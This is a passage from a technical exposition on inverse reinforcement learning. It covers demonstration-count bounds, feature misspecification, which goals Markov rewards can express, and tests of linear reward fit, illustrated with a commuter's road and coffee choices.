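The bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but fewer can be enough. It guarantees success in every environment and for every permitted weighting, including the least favourable, and its proof is loose at several steps. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation used a single two-minute trajectory for each driving style.

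### The price of an extra feature

Syed and Schapire prove a bound for their game in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The tolerance ε′ is at most ε/3, and equals ε/3 if the features fit the reward exactly and the planning and feature calculations are exact. The analysis also allows for cutting trajectories short. For the same accuracy and risk as before, 64 features need about 13,000 trajectories and 16,384 features need about 23,000. If the analyst doesn't know the signs of the weights and adds a negated copy of every feature, these numbers rise only to about 14,000 and 24,000.

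The two bounds differ because the proofs use different limits on the weights. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's estimated return can't exceed the largest error in any single feature estimate. Abbeel and Ng assume the same limit, but their proof uses only the weaker fact that the weights have a Euclidean length of at most 1. A hundred weights of 0.1 each satisfy the weaker limit, although they add up to 10. If all hundred feature estimates are off by 0.01 in the same direction, the return is off by 0.1, whereas under the stricter limit it would be off by at most 0.01. Getting the error down to 0.01 under the weaker limit requires estimates ten times as accurate, and so a hundred times as many trajectories.

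Syed and Schapire believed, after communicating with Abbeel, that the lower count also applies to the projection method. This is easy to check in the case Abbeel and Ng prove in full, where some mixture of policies could produce the estimated feature expectations exactly. If their proof uses the largest error in any single feature expectation instead of the Euclidean error, the bound loses its leading k and is otherwise unchanged. The requirement then falls to about 1,400 trajectories for 64 features and 2,500 for 16,384.

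The logarithm helps mainly with candidate features that turn out to have little or no weight. Important features can still greatly increase the number of trajectories needed. Suppose a driver cares about a hundred things, with a weight of 0.1 on each. To satisfy the stricter limit, the analyst has to divide her reward by 10, so a shortfall that used to count as 10 now counts as 1. Keeping the same real accuracy then takes a hundred times as many trajectories, which brings back the factor of k.

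The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the kind of feature. A bound on the return by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour depends on the sum of the variances of the feature totals, the largest possible length of a trajectory's vector of totals, and the Euclidean length of the weights, but not explicitly on the number of features. For a grid with one indicator per region, exactly one feature equals 1 at each step, so the rescaled totals are shares of time that add up to 1. The summed variance and the length of the vector of totals are then both at most 1, however finely the analyst divides the grid. For the same accuracy and risk as before, and with the entropy bonus set to zero, the bound is about 2,900 trajectories for either 64 regions or 16,384 single cells, so most of the 42 million came from the method of proof.

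### Learning curves on a grid

Abbeel and Ng measured performance on the 128 by 128 grid with 64 square regions as they varied the number of expert trajectories from 1 to 100,000. They averaged the results over 20 randomly generated grids. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, so six or seven regions typically had one. The discount factor was 0.99, as in the calculations above.

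They ran their algorithm once with all 64 indicators and once with only the indicators of the rewarded regions, without revealing the sizes of the rewards. They compared it with three ways of copying the expert directly:

- The simplest repeats whatever the expert did in a cell and acts at random in cells where nobody has seen her.
- Another assigns every region a fixed probability for each action, equal to the expert's frequencies there.
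- The last always takes the expert's most common action in the region.

With all 64 features, the algorithm needed only a few trajectories to approach the expert's return, far fewer than any of the direct methods. It needed even fewer when it was given the regions that mattered. The bounds also fall with fewer features, and the first drops from 92,000 trajectories to about 5,700 when k goes from 64 to 6, but the algorithm needed far fewer trajectories than either figure.

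The two region-based policies beat cell-by-cell copying at first because they generalise from one cell to its neighbours, but they never reached the expert's performance because the best direction can differ between cells in the same region. Cell-by-cell copying doesn't have this limit, but it learns slowly. If a trajectory lasts about 100 steps, covering all 16,384 cells would take at least 164 trajectories, even if the expert never visited a cell twice.

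The experiment favoured linear IRL in three ways. The features introduced no bias. The planner was given the transition probabilities and didn't have to learn them from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the set their algorithm produced, but a user without the true reward would have to pick out that policy by inspection.

Learning a reward does not always take fewer demonstrations than learning a policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that behavioural cloning with a simple d-feature policy class can match the rate they prove for a d-feature reward. IRL has the advantage if the reward has a short description and the policy does not, as on this grid, but cloning does better if the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

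*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes a related argument for single-step problems, where the learner sees a question and a good answer to it. It assumes a limited class of rewards instead of a limited class of policies, and argues that this is a strictly weaker assumption. Its method, which is similar to Syed and Schapire's, needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class. That number can still rise substantially with each added feature. If each of k weights can take ten values, the class contains $10^k$ rewards, and the logarithm of that number is about 2.3k.

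### Bias plus variance

Most of these counts assume that the features fit the reward exactly. Syed and Schapire also cover an imperfect fit. If the best weighting misses the true reward by up to $\varepsilon_R$ in some state, their bound subtracts $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ from the tolerance ε before dividing by three, because the error can accumulate over the whole run for both the expert and the apprentice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, an $\varepsilon_R$ of 0.025 halves the tolerance and raises the requirement for 64 features from 13,000 to about 52,000 trajectories. An $\varepsilon_R$ of 0.05 reduces the tolerance to zero, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for any number of demonstrations.

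Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour separate the two sources of error more cleanly for the min-max method with an entropy bonus. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how closely the learned policy reproduces the expert's trajectories. The divergence is the average, over trajectories the expert produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's probability under her policy and its probability under the learned one. It is zero if both policies produce each trajectory equally often. At 0.05, the learned policy typically gives her trajectories about 5% less probability than her own policy does.

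For n demonstrated trajectories, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

$$\text{KL}(\text{expert}, \text{learned}) \lesssim \text{KL}(\text{expert}, \text{best in class}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{d_\star \log(1/\delta)}{n} + \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{n^2}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the bias, the second is the variance, and β is the strength of the entropy bonus. The effective dimension $d_\star$ measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to how sharply the loss curves around the best weights. If the reward class is well-specified and transitions are deterministic, $d_\star$ equals βd, where d is the number of features, and the average variance term is close to d/(2n) for large n.

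The 1/(2n) can be derived from the commuter example. The commuter takes the motorway on a fraction p = 0.73 of days, and a reward with one weight can match any such fraction. After n days, the observed fraction has variance p(1−p)/n. For a small error e in the fraction, the KL divergence is about $e^2/(2p(1-p))$. The average of $e^2$ is the variance, so substituting it cancels p(1−p) and leaves 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 days. Each further independent weight adds the same amount.

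Random transitions can increase the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose that the motorway takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, the back road always takes 32, and minutes are the only feature. The min-max method fits her average travel time, so an unlucky run of jams has the same effect as extra trips on the back road. With β = 1, the effective dimension is about 3.6, so estimating her single weight takes as much data as estimating 3.6 weights would without the jams. Maximum likelihood depends only on which road she chose, so its effective dimension would stay at 1.

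The theorem requires less of the expert than one might expect. She doesn't need to be optimal for any reward in the class, and she doesn't need to visit every state. It does assume the following:

- The trajectories are independent, and the analyst can compute the best policy for each reward, so she has access to the transition probabilities.
- The reward is linear, with limits on the sizes of the features and weights. (The proof also uses the convexity of the min-max loss in the weights.)
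- The loss curves in every direction. This fails for the commuter with one toll level, but the analyst can repair it by ignoring combinations of weights that don't affect behaviour.
- n exceeds a threshold, which rises with the effective dimension and as the curvature gets weaker. A second version of the theorem has no threshold but carries larger constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the number of demonstrations needed to estimate the weights must grow linearly with the number of features. In the well-specified deterministic case, no method can make the squared error in the weights, scaled by the loss's curvature, shrink faster than order d/n. This is compatible with Syed and Schapire's logarithmic bound because reproducing the expert's return under limited weights requires only roughly correct feature totals, whereas reproducing the probabilities of her trajectories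 requires every weight that affects them.

### When five features beat two hundred

Suppose an analyst can use either 5 features that leave a bias of 0.05 or 200 features that leave none. If we take the variance to be d/(2n), the expected divergence is 0.05 + 5/(2n) with 5 features and 200/(2n) with 200.

| Trajectories | 5 features, bias 0.05 | 200 features, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.200 |
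| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| 1,950 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 20,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The short list of features has a lower error than the long list until about 1,950 trajectories. Beyond that, more data barely reduces its error, while the error of the long list continues to fall. The crossover is the difference in the number of features divided by twice the bias, here 195/0.1. It would be at 19,500 trajectories with a bias of 0.005 and at 195 with a bias of 0.5.

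These numbers are illustrative. The formula d/(2n) is exact only in the limit of many trajectories and for a well-specified class, and the short list is misspecified. This makes little difference, since tripling the short list's effective dimension from 5 to 15 moves the crossover only to 1,850. The formula is less reliable for the long list at the top of the table, where 500 trajectories must determine 200 weights and may well fall below the theorem's threshold. The comparison also assumes that the analyst fits all 200 weights freely. If most of them are zero, penalizing the sum of their absolute values could move the crossover earlier.

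The crossover would also look different if the analyst cared only about return. The variance part of a return guarantee shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes four times as much data, while halving the variance part of the KL divergence takes only twice as much.

### Estimating every compatible reward

The bounds so far concern one policy or one set of weights. Since many rewards explain the same behaviour, some researchers prefer to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, and choose among them later.

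Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study linear MDPs, in which both the transition probabilities and the rewards are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that, even with this structure, any algorithm that reliably estimates the whole feasible set needs a number of expert samples that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even when the expert never randomises and the learner can query the expert's action in any state.

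The result is less surprising in the commuter's case, where the reward has only two weights but any junction might supply an inequality that narrows their possible values. Suppose her choices at 999 junctions are consistent with valuing a dollar at anywhere between two and three minutes. At the thousandth, she turns down a detour that would have saved a dollar for 2.1 extra minutes, so a dollar is worth at most 2.1 minutes to her. An analyst who never asks about that junction will wrongly include rewards that value a dollar at between 2.1 and three minutes.

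The obstacle is learning the expert's policy, not the environment. If the learner already knows the policy, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm can estimate the feasible set, and the number of exploratory episodes it needs depends on d rather than the number of states.

For the usual case of an unknown policy they propose a less demanding goal, which they call rewards compatibility. Instead of asking whether a reward makes the expert exactly optimal, they ask how much she would lose by following her own policy if that reward were the true one:

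$$\text{non-compatibility}(r) = \text{best return under } r - \text{expert's return under } r.$$

The feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero. The new task is to decide whether any proposed reward scores below a threshold. For a linear reward, the learner again needs only the expert's d feature expectations from the demonstrations, and the number of expert trajectories that suffices grows in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors. For an arbitrary reward on states and actions, the bound replaces d with the number of state-action pairs. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, that would be 65,536 instead of 64, a factor of 1,024.

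Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who chooses a muffin over cake and a bad vegetable soup. The table gives her true reward and three alternatives from their example, and adds the expected value difference.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility | Expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
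| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

The feasible set rejects A, B and C alike, although A is almost right. Non-compatibility distinguishes A from B, as intended. But it gives A and C the same score, and anyone who planned with C would serve the expert soup. The paper acknowledges that demonstrations of muffin-eating carry no information about how she ranks cake and soup. The algorithm can therefore check a reward against the demonstrations efficiently, but a low non-compatibility score does not make the reward safe to optimise. The paper concedes that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications, and it leaves experiments to later work.

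A short list of features can supply information that the demonstrations lack. If the only feature is sweetness, equal to 1 for the muffin and the cake and 0 for the soup, then no weight can produce reward C, and any positive weight leads to the muffin or the cake. The analyst can no longer tell those two apart, but choosing the wrong one lowers the expert's reward by at most 0.01.

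## Rewards that no weighting of the features can express

A short list of features helps only if some weighting of those features comes close to the expert's reward. Sometimes no weighting does, and an example with two features and one decision is enough to show this.

Suppose the commuter can stop for coffee at two places, one early in the drive and one late. One coffee is pleasant, but two make her jittery and late for work. Let a be 1 if she makes the early stop and b be 1 if she makes the late one. She picks her whole route before leaving, so each trip is a single choice among four routes. Her true rewards are 0 for no stop, 1 for either stop alone and −1 for both.

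A weighted sum gives these routes 0, $w_a$, $w_b$ and $w_a + w_b$. She prefers the early stop to no stop, so $w_a$ must be positive. She also prefers the late stop alone to both stops, so $w_b > w_a + w_b$, and $w_a$ must be negative. No pair of weights can reproduce her preferences because the two features interact, meaning the worth of one depends on the value of the other.

Suppose she makes the early stop on half the days and the late stop on the other half. The table compares her policy with two others.

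| Route | (a, b) | True reward | Commuter | Opposite mixture | Maximum-entropy fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Early stop | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Late stop | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both stops | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Feature expectations | | | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Average true reward | | | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

An analyst who matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly may still end up with the opposite mixture, which takes none of her routes and gets 1.5 less reward per trip. The guarantee for feature matching doesn't apply because it assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of a and b.

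Maximum-entropy IRL does little better. With both weights at zero, its model predicts that she takes each route on a quarter of days. This matches her feature expectations, so the gradient is zero and the fit stops. The analyst would conclude that she doesn't care which route she takes. A planner given these weights would rank all routes equally and could choose the one with both stops, which would lower her reward by 2 per trip.

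Adding the product ab as a third feature fixes this. The weights (1, 1, −3) then reproduce all four rewards, since 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Matching also works again, because the commuter's expectation for ab is zero and only her mixture of routes combines this value with 0.5 for a and for b.

### What a misfit can cost

When the features don't fit exactly, Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as a weighted sum plus a residual ε(s), the part that the weighted sum misses in state s. We can also allow a constant c, which raises the return of every policy by the same amount and so affects no comparison:

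$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) + c + \varepsilon(s)$$

Let $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty$ be the largest absolute value of the residual in any state, and let π be a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. The difference between their true returns is

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) = w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varepsilon(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi_E\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varepsilon(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

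The first term on the right is zero because the features match. Each of the remaining sums has an absolute value of at most $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which equals $\|\varepsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case the expert collects the full residual with a plus sign and the apprentice collects it with a minus sign, so

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \le \frac{2\|\varepsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

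This holds for every w and c, including those no algorithm has found, so we can use whichever pair leaves the smallest residual.

For the coffee routes, that choice is −0.5 for each stop and a constant of 0.75. The residuals are then +0.75 on the two routes with one stop and −0.75 on the other two. No other weights and constant can make the largest residual smaller. If we add the rewards for no stop and both stops and subtract those for the single stops, the true rewards give −3, while any weighted sum plus a constant gives zero. The four residuals must account for this difference of 3, so at least one must be 0.75 or more in absolute value. With a single step, γ doesn't affect the bound, which is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, exactly the amount the opposite mixture loses.

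The same formula bounds the loss from planning with a particular weighting, if we use the residual which that weighting leaves. The planner's policy is at least as good as any other under the weighted sum, so any loss must come from the residual. With zero weights, the residual is 1 and the bound is 2, which equals the loss from taking the route with both stops.

Abbeel and Ng call the effect of a misfit a "graceful degradation" and bound the loss by $O(\|\varepsilon\|_\infty)$. The O notation omits the factor 2/(1−γ), which is 200 for the discount factor of 0.99 they used on their grid. Syed and Schapire's bound includes this factor.

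Whether a factor of 200 is a problem depends on how large the total return is. If the commuter makes the coffee choice every morning and γ = 0.99, the opposite mixture loses 150 in total, but her own return is 100 rather than 1, so the loss has grown in proportion to her return. The problem is worse for a delivery robot that earns 1 only once, on arrival. If its features leave out how much it gets in people's way, and this is worth between −0.01 and +0.01 per step, two policies with identical features can differ in return by up to 0.02 × 100 = 2, at least twice what the delivery is worth. With γ = 0.9 they could differ by only 0.2.

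The bound describes the worst case, in which the expert and the apprentice spend all their time in states where the residual is largest, with one sign in the expert's states and the opposite sign in the apprentice's. A large residual in states that neither of them visits has no effect until the environment changes.

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) is less reassuring than Abbeel and Ng. It points out that when the true cost (a reward with its sign reversed) lies outside the assumed class, the apprentice is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. This is compatible with the bound, which replaces the exact guarantee with one that is weaker by the residual term. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) gives the same limitation of linear cost classes as a reason for developing a more expressive method.

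### Misfits that new features repair

If the true reward depends only on the current state and action, adding the right feature will always make a linear reward fit, because the true reward itself could be that feature. Several common misfits can be fixed this way.

A driver may feel unsafe whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres and not care about the gap otherwise. With the gap in metres as the feature, any weight makes going from 80 to 90 metres exactly as valuable as going from 10 to 20. An indicator feature for gaps under 20 metres fixes this. A weight on speed likewise can't express diminishing returns. If speeding up from 30 to 40 km/h is worth more to her than speeding up from 90 to 100, the logarithm of speed may fit where speed does not.

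Whether a feature raises or lowers the reward can also depend on other features. Levine, Popović and Koltun tested this in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, using a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward is negative within three cells of colour 1, unless the cell is also within two cells of colour 2, in which case it is positive. It is zero everywhere else. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ indicate whether a cell is within these distances of colours 1 and 2, and the rewards are −1 and +1, the reward is $-n_1 + 2n_1n_2$. A weighted sum of $n_1$ and $n_2$ that is negative near colour 1 alone and positive near both colours must also be positive near colour 2 alone, where the true reward is zero.

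Levine and colleagues found that linear maximum-entropy IRL was less accurate because a weighted sum of the features could not express the interaction between them. Accuracy fell further when they replaced the indicators for every distance with the raw distances, because the weighted sum then could not express the thresholds either.

*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) defends linearity by arguing that the true cost usually depends on just a few key properties, and that an algorithm can learn nonlinear features from raw observations. Learned features would handle all the cases above, provided that the algorithm finds the right functions. The argument from few properties is weaker, because a reward can depend on a few properties without being linear in them. The commuter's reward depends on exactly two properties, and no weighting of them fits it, even though the analyst has both.

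### Misfits that need memory

Suppose instead that the commuter decides about each coffee when she reaches the café. The state is her location, so a Markov reward can depend only on where she is and what she does there. Let $r_1$ be what stopping early adds to her return compared with driving past, and $r_2$ what stopping late adds. Ignoring discounting, the four trips are worth 0, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$, and the same contradiction appears. No new feature of her current location and action can help, because $r_1$ and $r_2$ could already be any numbers, and a neural network that takes only the current state and action as input fails for the same reason.

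In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a counterexample with the same structure, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. They consider three ways of stating what someone wants: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that, for each of the three, there are some goals that no Markov reward can express. One such goal is that an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. No Markov reward can express this because whether north is the right move from a cell depends on how the agent got there.

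Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all their settings, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another.

The check is a linear programme, much like Ng and Russell's. It uses each policy's expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair, so that the policy's value is linear in the unknown rewards. The programme maximises a margin under two constraints: all acceptable policies must have equal value, and that value must exceed, by at least the margin, the value of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a suitable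 reward. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

An analyst can also run this programme with the feature weights as the unknowns, since each policy's value is then w · μ(π). If the programme fails with weights but succeeds with a separate, freely chosen reward for each state and action, the analyst needs better features. If it fails both ways, features of the current state will not be enough. The programme fails only with weights when the commuter chooses her whole route in advance, but it fails both ways when she decides at each café. To run it, the analyst must know every policy that she finds acceptable, and demonstrations come from only one.

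The remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. If the state at the second café records whether she has already had a coffee, the reward is a weighted sum again, with the same 1 and −3 as before. A stop is worth 1, and a stop when she has already had a coffee is worth 3 less.

Each such yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them could multiply it by 1,024. The analyst also has to know which facts to record. Reward machines store this memory in a small automaton. Its state changes when something relevant happens and determines the current reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) argues that Zhou and Li's version, which lets the reward be any function of the whole trajectory so far, over-complicates matters and in theory makes the machine unnecessary. The problem also arises outside invented tasks, because animals' choices can depend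 on their history.

### When a goal has a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply to these counterexamples by asking what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to exist. (The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.) They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

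- Completeness: the person can compare any two distributions, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her preferences don't run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, the four axioms guarantee a utility u for whole histories whose average ranks the distributions correctly. One can then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. So any goal that satisfies the axioms can be expressed by a reward if the reward may depend on the complete past.

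To make do with the latest step alone, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible continuations A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), but it must not change in any other way:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

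They prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold. The discount factor may differ from step to step.

The commuter at the cafés breaks the fifth axiom. Without an early coffee, stopping late is better than driving past by 1. After an early coffee, stopping late lowers her total from 1 to −1, so it is worse by 2. The factor γ(t) would therefore have to be −2. On this account, the problem in the coffee example is an incomplete description of the state, which a fuller description fixes.

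Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the person insists on a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that policies that produce identical histories rank equally. This assumption doesn't limit IRL, since no demonstration could reveal such a preference.

Risk aversion is often another memory problem, because the right choice in a state can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose an agent values a total return G at √G and must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. With nothing earned so far, it takes the 5, because √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble's average value is about 1.66. If it has already collected 100, it takes the gamble, whose average value is now about 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain 5.

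Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return under the other. So no Markov reward can turn G into √G, or into any of the other usual risk-averse utilities. They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where paths never rejoin, although the reward would then be tailored to that environment. Each state in a tree can have only one past, so it already contains the history. In other environments, adding the running total to the state makes these utilities expressible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that augments the state in a similar way to handle goals such as keeping a total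 within a range.

### Goals that memory does not repair

Some goals break one of the first four axioms, and then even complete memory doesn't help. In the road example without coffee, the motorway takes 20 minutes and costs $4, while the back road takes 32 minutes and is free. If the commuter wants the shortest average trip with an average toll of at most $2, she takes the motorway on a random half of days, for an average of 26 minutes and $2.

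Under any reward, a policy that takes the motorway with probability p has an expected return of p times the motorway's return plus (1−p) times the back road's. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or is the same for every p. No reward can therefore make p = 1/2 better than every other choice. Adding memory of earlier events in the trip doesn't change this, because the expected return is still linear in p.

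The commuter's preferences violate the independence axiom. She ranks taking the back road every day above taking the motorway every day, because the latter would exceed her budget. If she switches half the days in each plan to the back road, the first plan doesn't change but the second becomes her favourite policy, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constraints of this kind can also violate continuity.

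Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about goals that combine several rewards. Suppose that someone ranks policies by applying any rule at all to their expected totals for k different rewards. If some Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the k rewards does too. They show that the following rules have no Markov reward, apart from degenerate cases:

- maximise one total and use the next only to break ties;
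- maximise the smallest total;
- count how many totals reach their thresholds;
- maximise one total once another has reached its threshold.

If the k rewards are the features, their expected totals are the feature expectations. So if an expert ranks policies only by their feature expectations, either a weighted sum of the features captures her ranking or no Markov reward does, not even one represented by a neural network. Nonlinear rewards can help only when she distinguishes between policies with the same feature expectations, as with the coffee routes.

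It also means that feature matching handles the commuter's budget better than any reward does. A policy that averages 26 minutes and $2 satisfies her as well as her own, whatever rule she applies to those two numbers. The problem arises when the analyst applies the fitted weights to a different situation. A maximum-entropy model values a dollar at three minutes to reproduce her even mix of the two roads. If the toll drops to $3, the motorway's time and toll are together equivalent to 29 minutes, against 32 for the other road, so a planner using those weights would take the motorway every day and exceed her budget by half. She would stay within her budget by taking it two days out of three.

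Penalties on variance also belong here, at least in part. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is heavy enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, and remembering the first reward does fix that choice. But ranking policies by mean minus variance also violates independence, so memory alone cannot reproduce the ranking. A certain 4 ranks above a certain 3, yet a coin toss between 4 and 0 scores 2 − 4 = −2, which is lower than the 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 for a coin toss between 3 and 0.

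Skalse and Abate's third group of goals concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does, for example that it should always be able to return to the start. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can penalise the states from which the agent can't return. But those states change with the environment, so except in trivial cases no fixed reward works in every environment. This matters for IRL because people often infer a reward to use it in a new environment.

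One objection to rebuilding the reward for each environment is that it is laborious and goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments. This objection is weaker for IRL methods that already assume known transition probabilities, because the analyst can use them to compute a feature for whether the agent can get back from a given state, and recompute it when the map changes.

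How serious these limits are depends on what we require of a reward. Skalse and Abate show that if a reward only has to make the expert's policy optimal, one exists for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. For example, a driver who puts safety strictly before speed violates continuity, because no amount of time saved makes up for any extra risk. But in a finite environment, a large enough weight on safety still leads to her best policy. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly because planners in complex environments usually return policies that fall short of the best. In IRL, a further reason is that a reward of 1 for copying the expert's action in each state makes her policy optimal but gives no guidance after a road closes.

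Psychologists have found evidence that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them, so the goals may be rational even if the behaviour is not. An IRL analyst can't rely on this reply so easily, because behaviour is all he has. Bowling and colleagues' theorem also depends on how they derive preferences between policies from preferences between histories, which Abel and Ho describe as only one natural choice.

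An agent can still pursue goals that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints, and they suggest that standard gradient methods could handle any goal that is a smooth function of the expected totals. Methods for inferring such goals from behaviour are much less developed. The residual bound doesn't help because it measures the distance from a true reward, which these goals don't have. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by approximating such a goal with an ordinary reward.

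## Checking whether a linear reward fits the behaviour

Nobody can calculate the residual without knowing the true reward. An analyst has only a list of features and some recorded behaviour, but he can use them to test whether any weighting of the features explains what the expert did. The tests run from the least demanding, which needs only the features of the expert's options, to the most demanding, which requires watching her under new conditions.

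### Separating chosen from unchosen actions

If the expert always acts optimally, the analyst can check for a misfit before fitting anything. Lazzati and colleagues give a condition for tasks with a fixed number of stages. At each stage, the analyst collects the features of the actions the expert sometimes takes in the states she visits and, separately, the features of the actions she never takes there. They state that if no stage has a hyperplane (a line for two features, a plane for three) that separates the two sets, then the only linear reward that makes her optimal is zero everywhere. This is because an action she takes must be worth at least as much as one she refuses, and when value is linear in the features, the boundary between higher and lower values is a hyperplane.

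In the coffee example, the commuter takes routes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and refuses (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two pairs are opposite corners of a square, so no line separates them. Subtracting each refused route from each chosen one gives four differences:

$$(1,0), \quad (0,-1), \quad (0,1), \quad (-1,0)$$

The weights must give each difference a value of at least zero. But the differences sum to (0, 0), so their values also sum to zero. Each value must therefore be zero, which means both weights must be zero.

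The argument works with any number of features. If some set of positive multipliers makes the differences cancel, every weighting that fits her choices scores each chosen action the same as the one she refused. If no such multipliers exist, some weighting scores at least one chosen action above the one she refused and none below. A linear programme can find either the multipliers or such a weighting.

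Taken literally, the published condition can rule out a linear reward that fits the expert's behaviour, because it pools the features of all the states the expert visits at the same stage. Suppose that minutes are the only feature and the commuter always takes the faster road. The two roads take 10 and 20 minutes on dry days, and 30 and 40 on wet days. She therefore chooses 10 and 30 and refuses 20 and 40, so no threshold separates the chosen times from the refused ones. Yet a weight of −1 on minutes explains every choice. It is safer to compare actions only within the same state, as in the differences for the coffee routes.

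In longer tasks, an action also affects what happens later, so the analyst can replace its features with the average feature totals the expert would collect by taking the action and then following her usual policy. The differences in these totals between her chosen action and the alternatives give the inequalities in Ng and Russell's linear programme. The test is whether some reward weights satisfy all the inequalities and make at least one of her choices affect her expected total reward.

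The test can fail even when no feature is missing. If the commuter takes the faster road at 999 junctions and absent-mindedly takes the slower one at the thousandth, positive multipliers can make the differences cancel, and the test rejects a reward that matches 99.9% of her choices. The test also can't be applied if she randomises over all her options, as the maximum-entropy model assumes, because then she refuses no actions.

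Passing this test is weak evidence for a linear reward unless there are many more comparisons than features. With 15 features, any choices a person makes in 15 comparisons fit some weighting, as long as the feature differences between the two options in each comparison are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others).

### Predicting trips that the fit has not used

For an expert who randomises, the natural test is prediction. The analyst sets some trips aside, fits the weights to the rest, and calculates the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to the trips he set aside. This is the held-out likelihood. He then repeats the calculation with a more flexible reward, such as one with products of features or a separate number for every state. If the flexible reward predicts clearly better, the weighted sum is missing something. (Whole trips should go into one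 part or the other, because choices within a trip are related.)

Suppose the commuter follows the maximum-entropy model with her true rewards of 0 for no stop, 1 for either stop alone and −1 for both. The table compares her choices with those predicted by the best-fitting weighted sum, which has a weight of about −0.19 on each stop.

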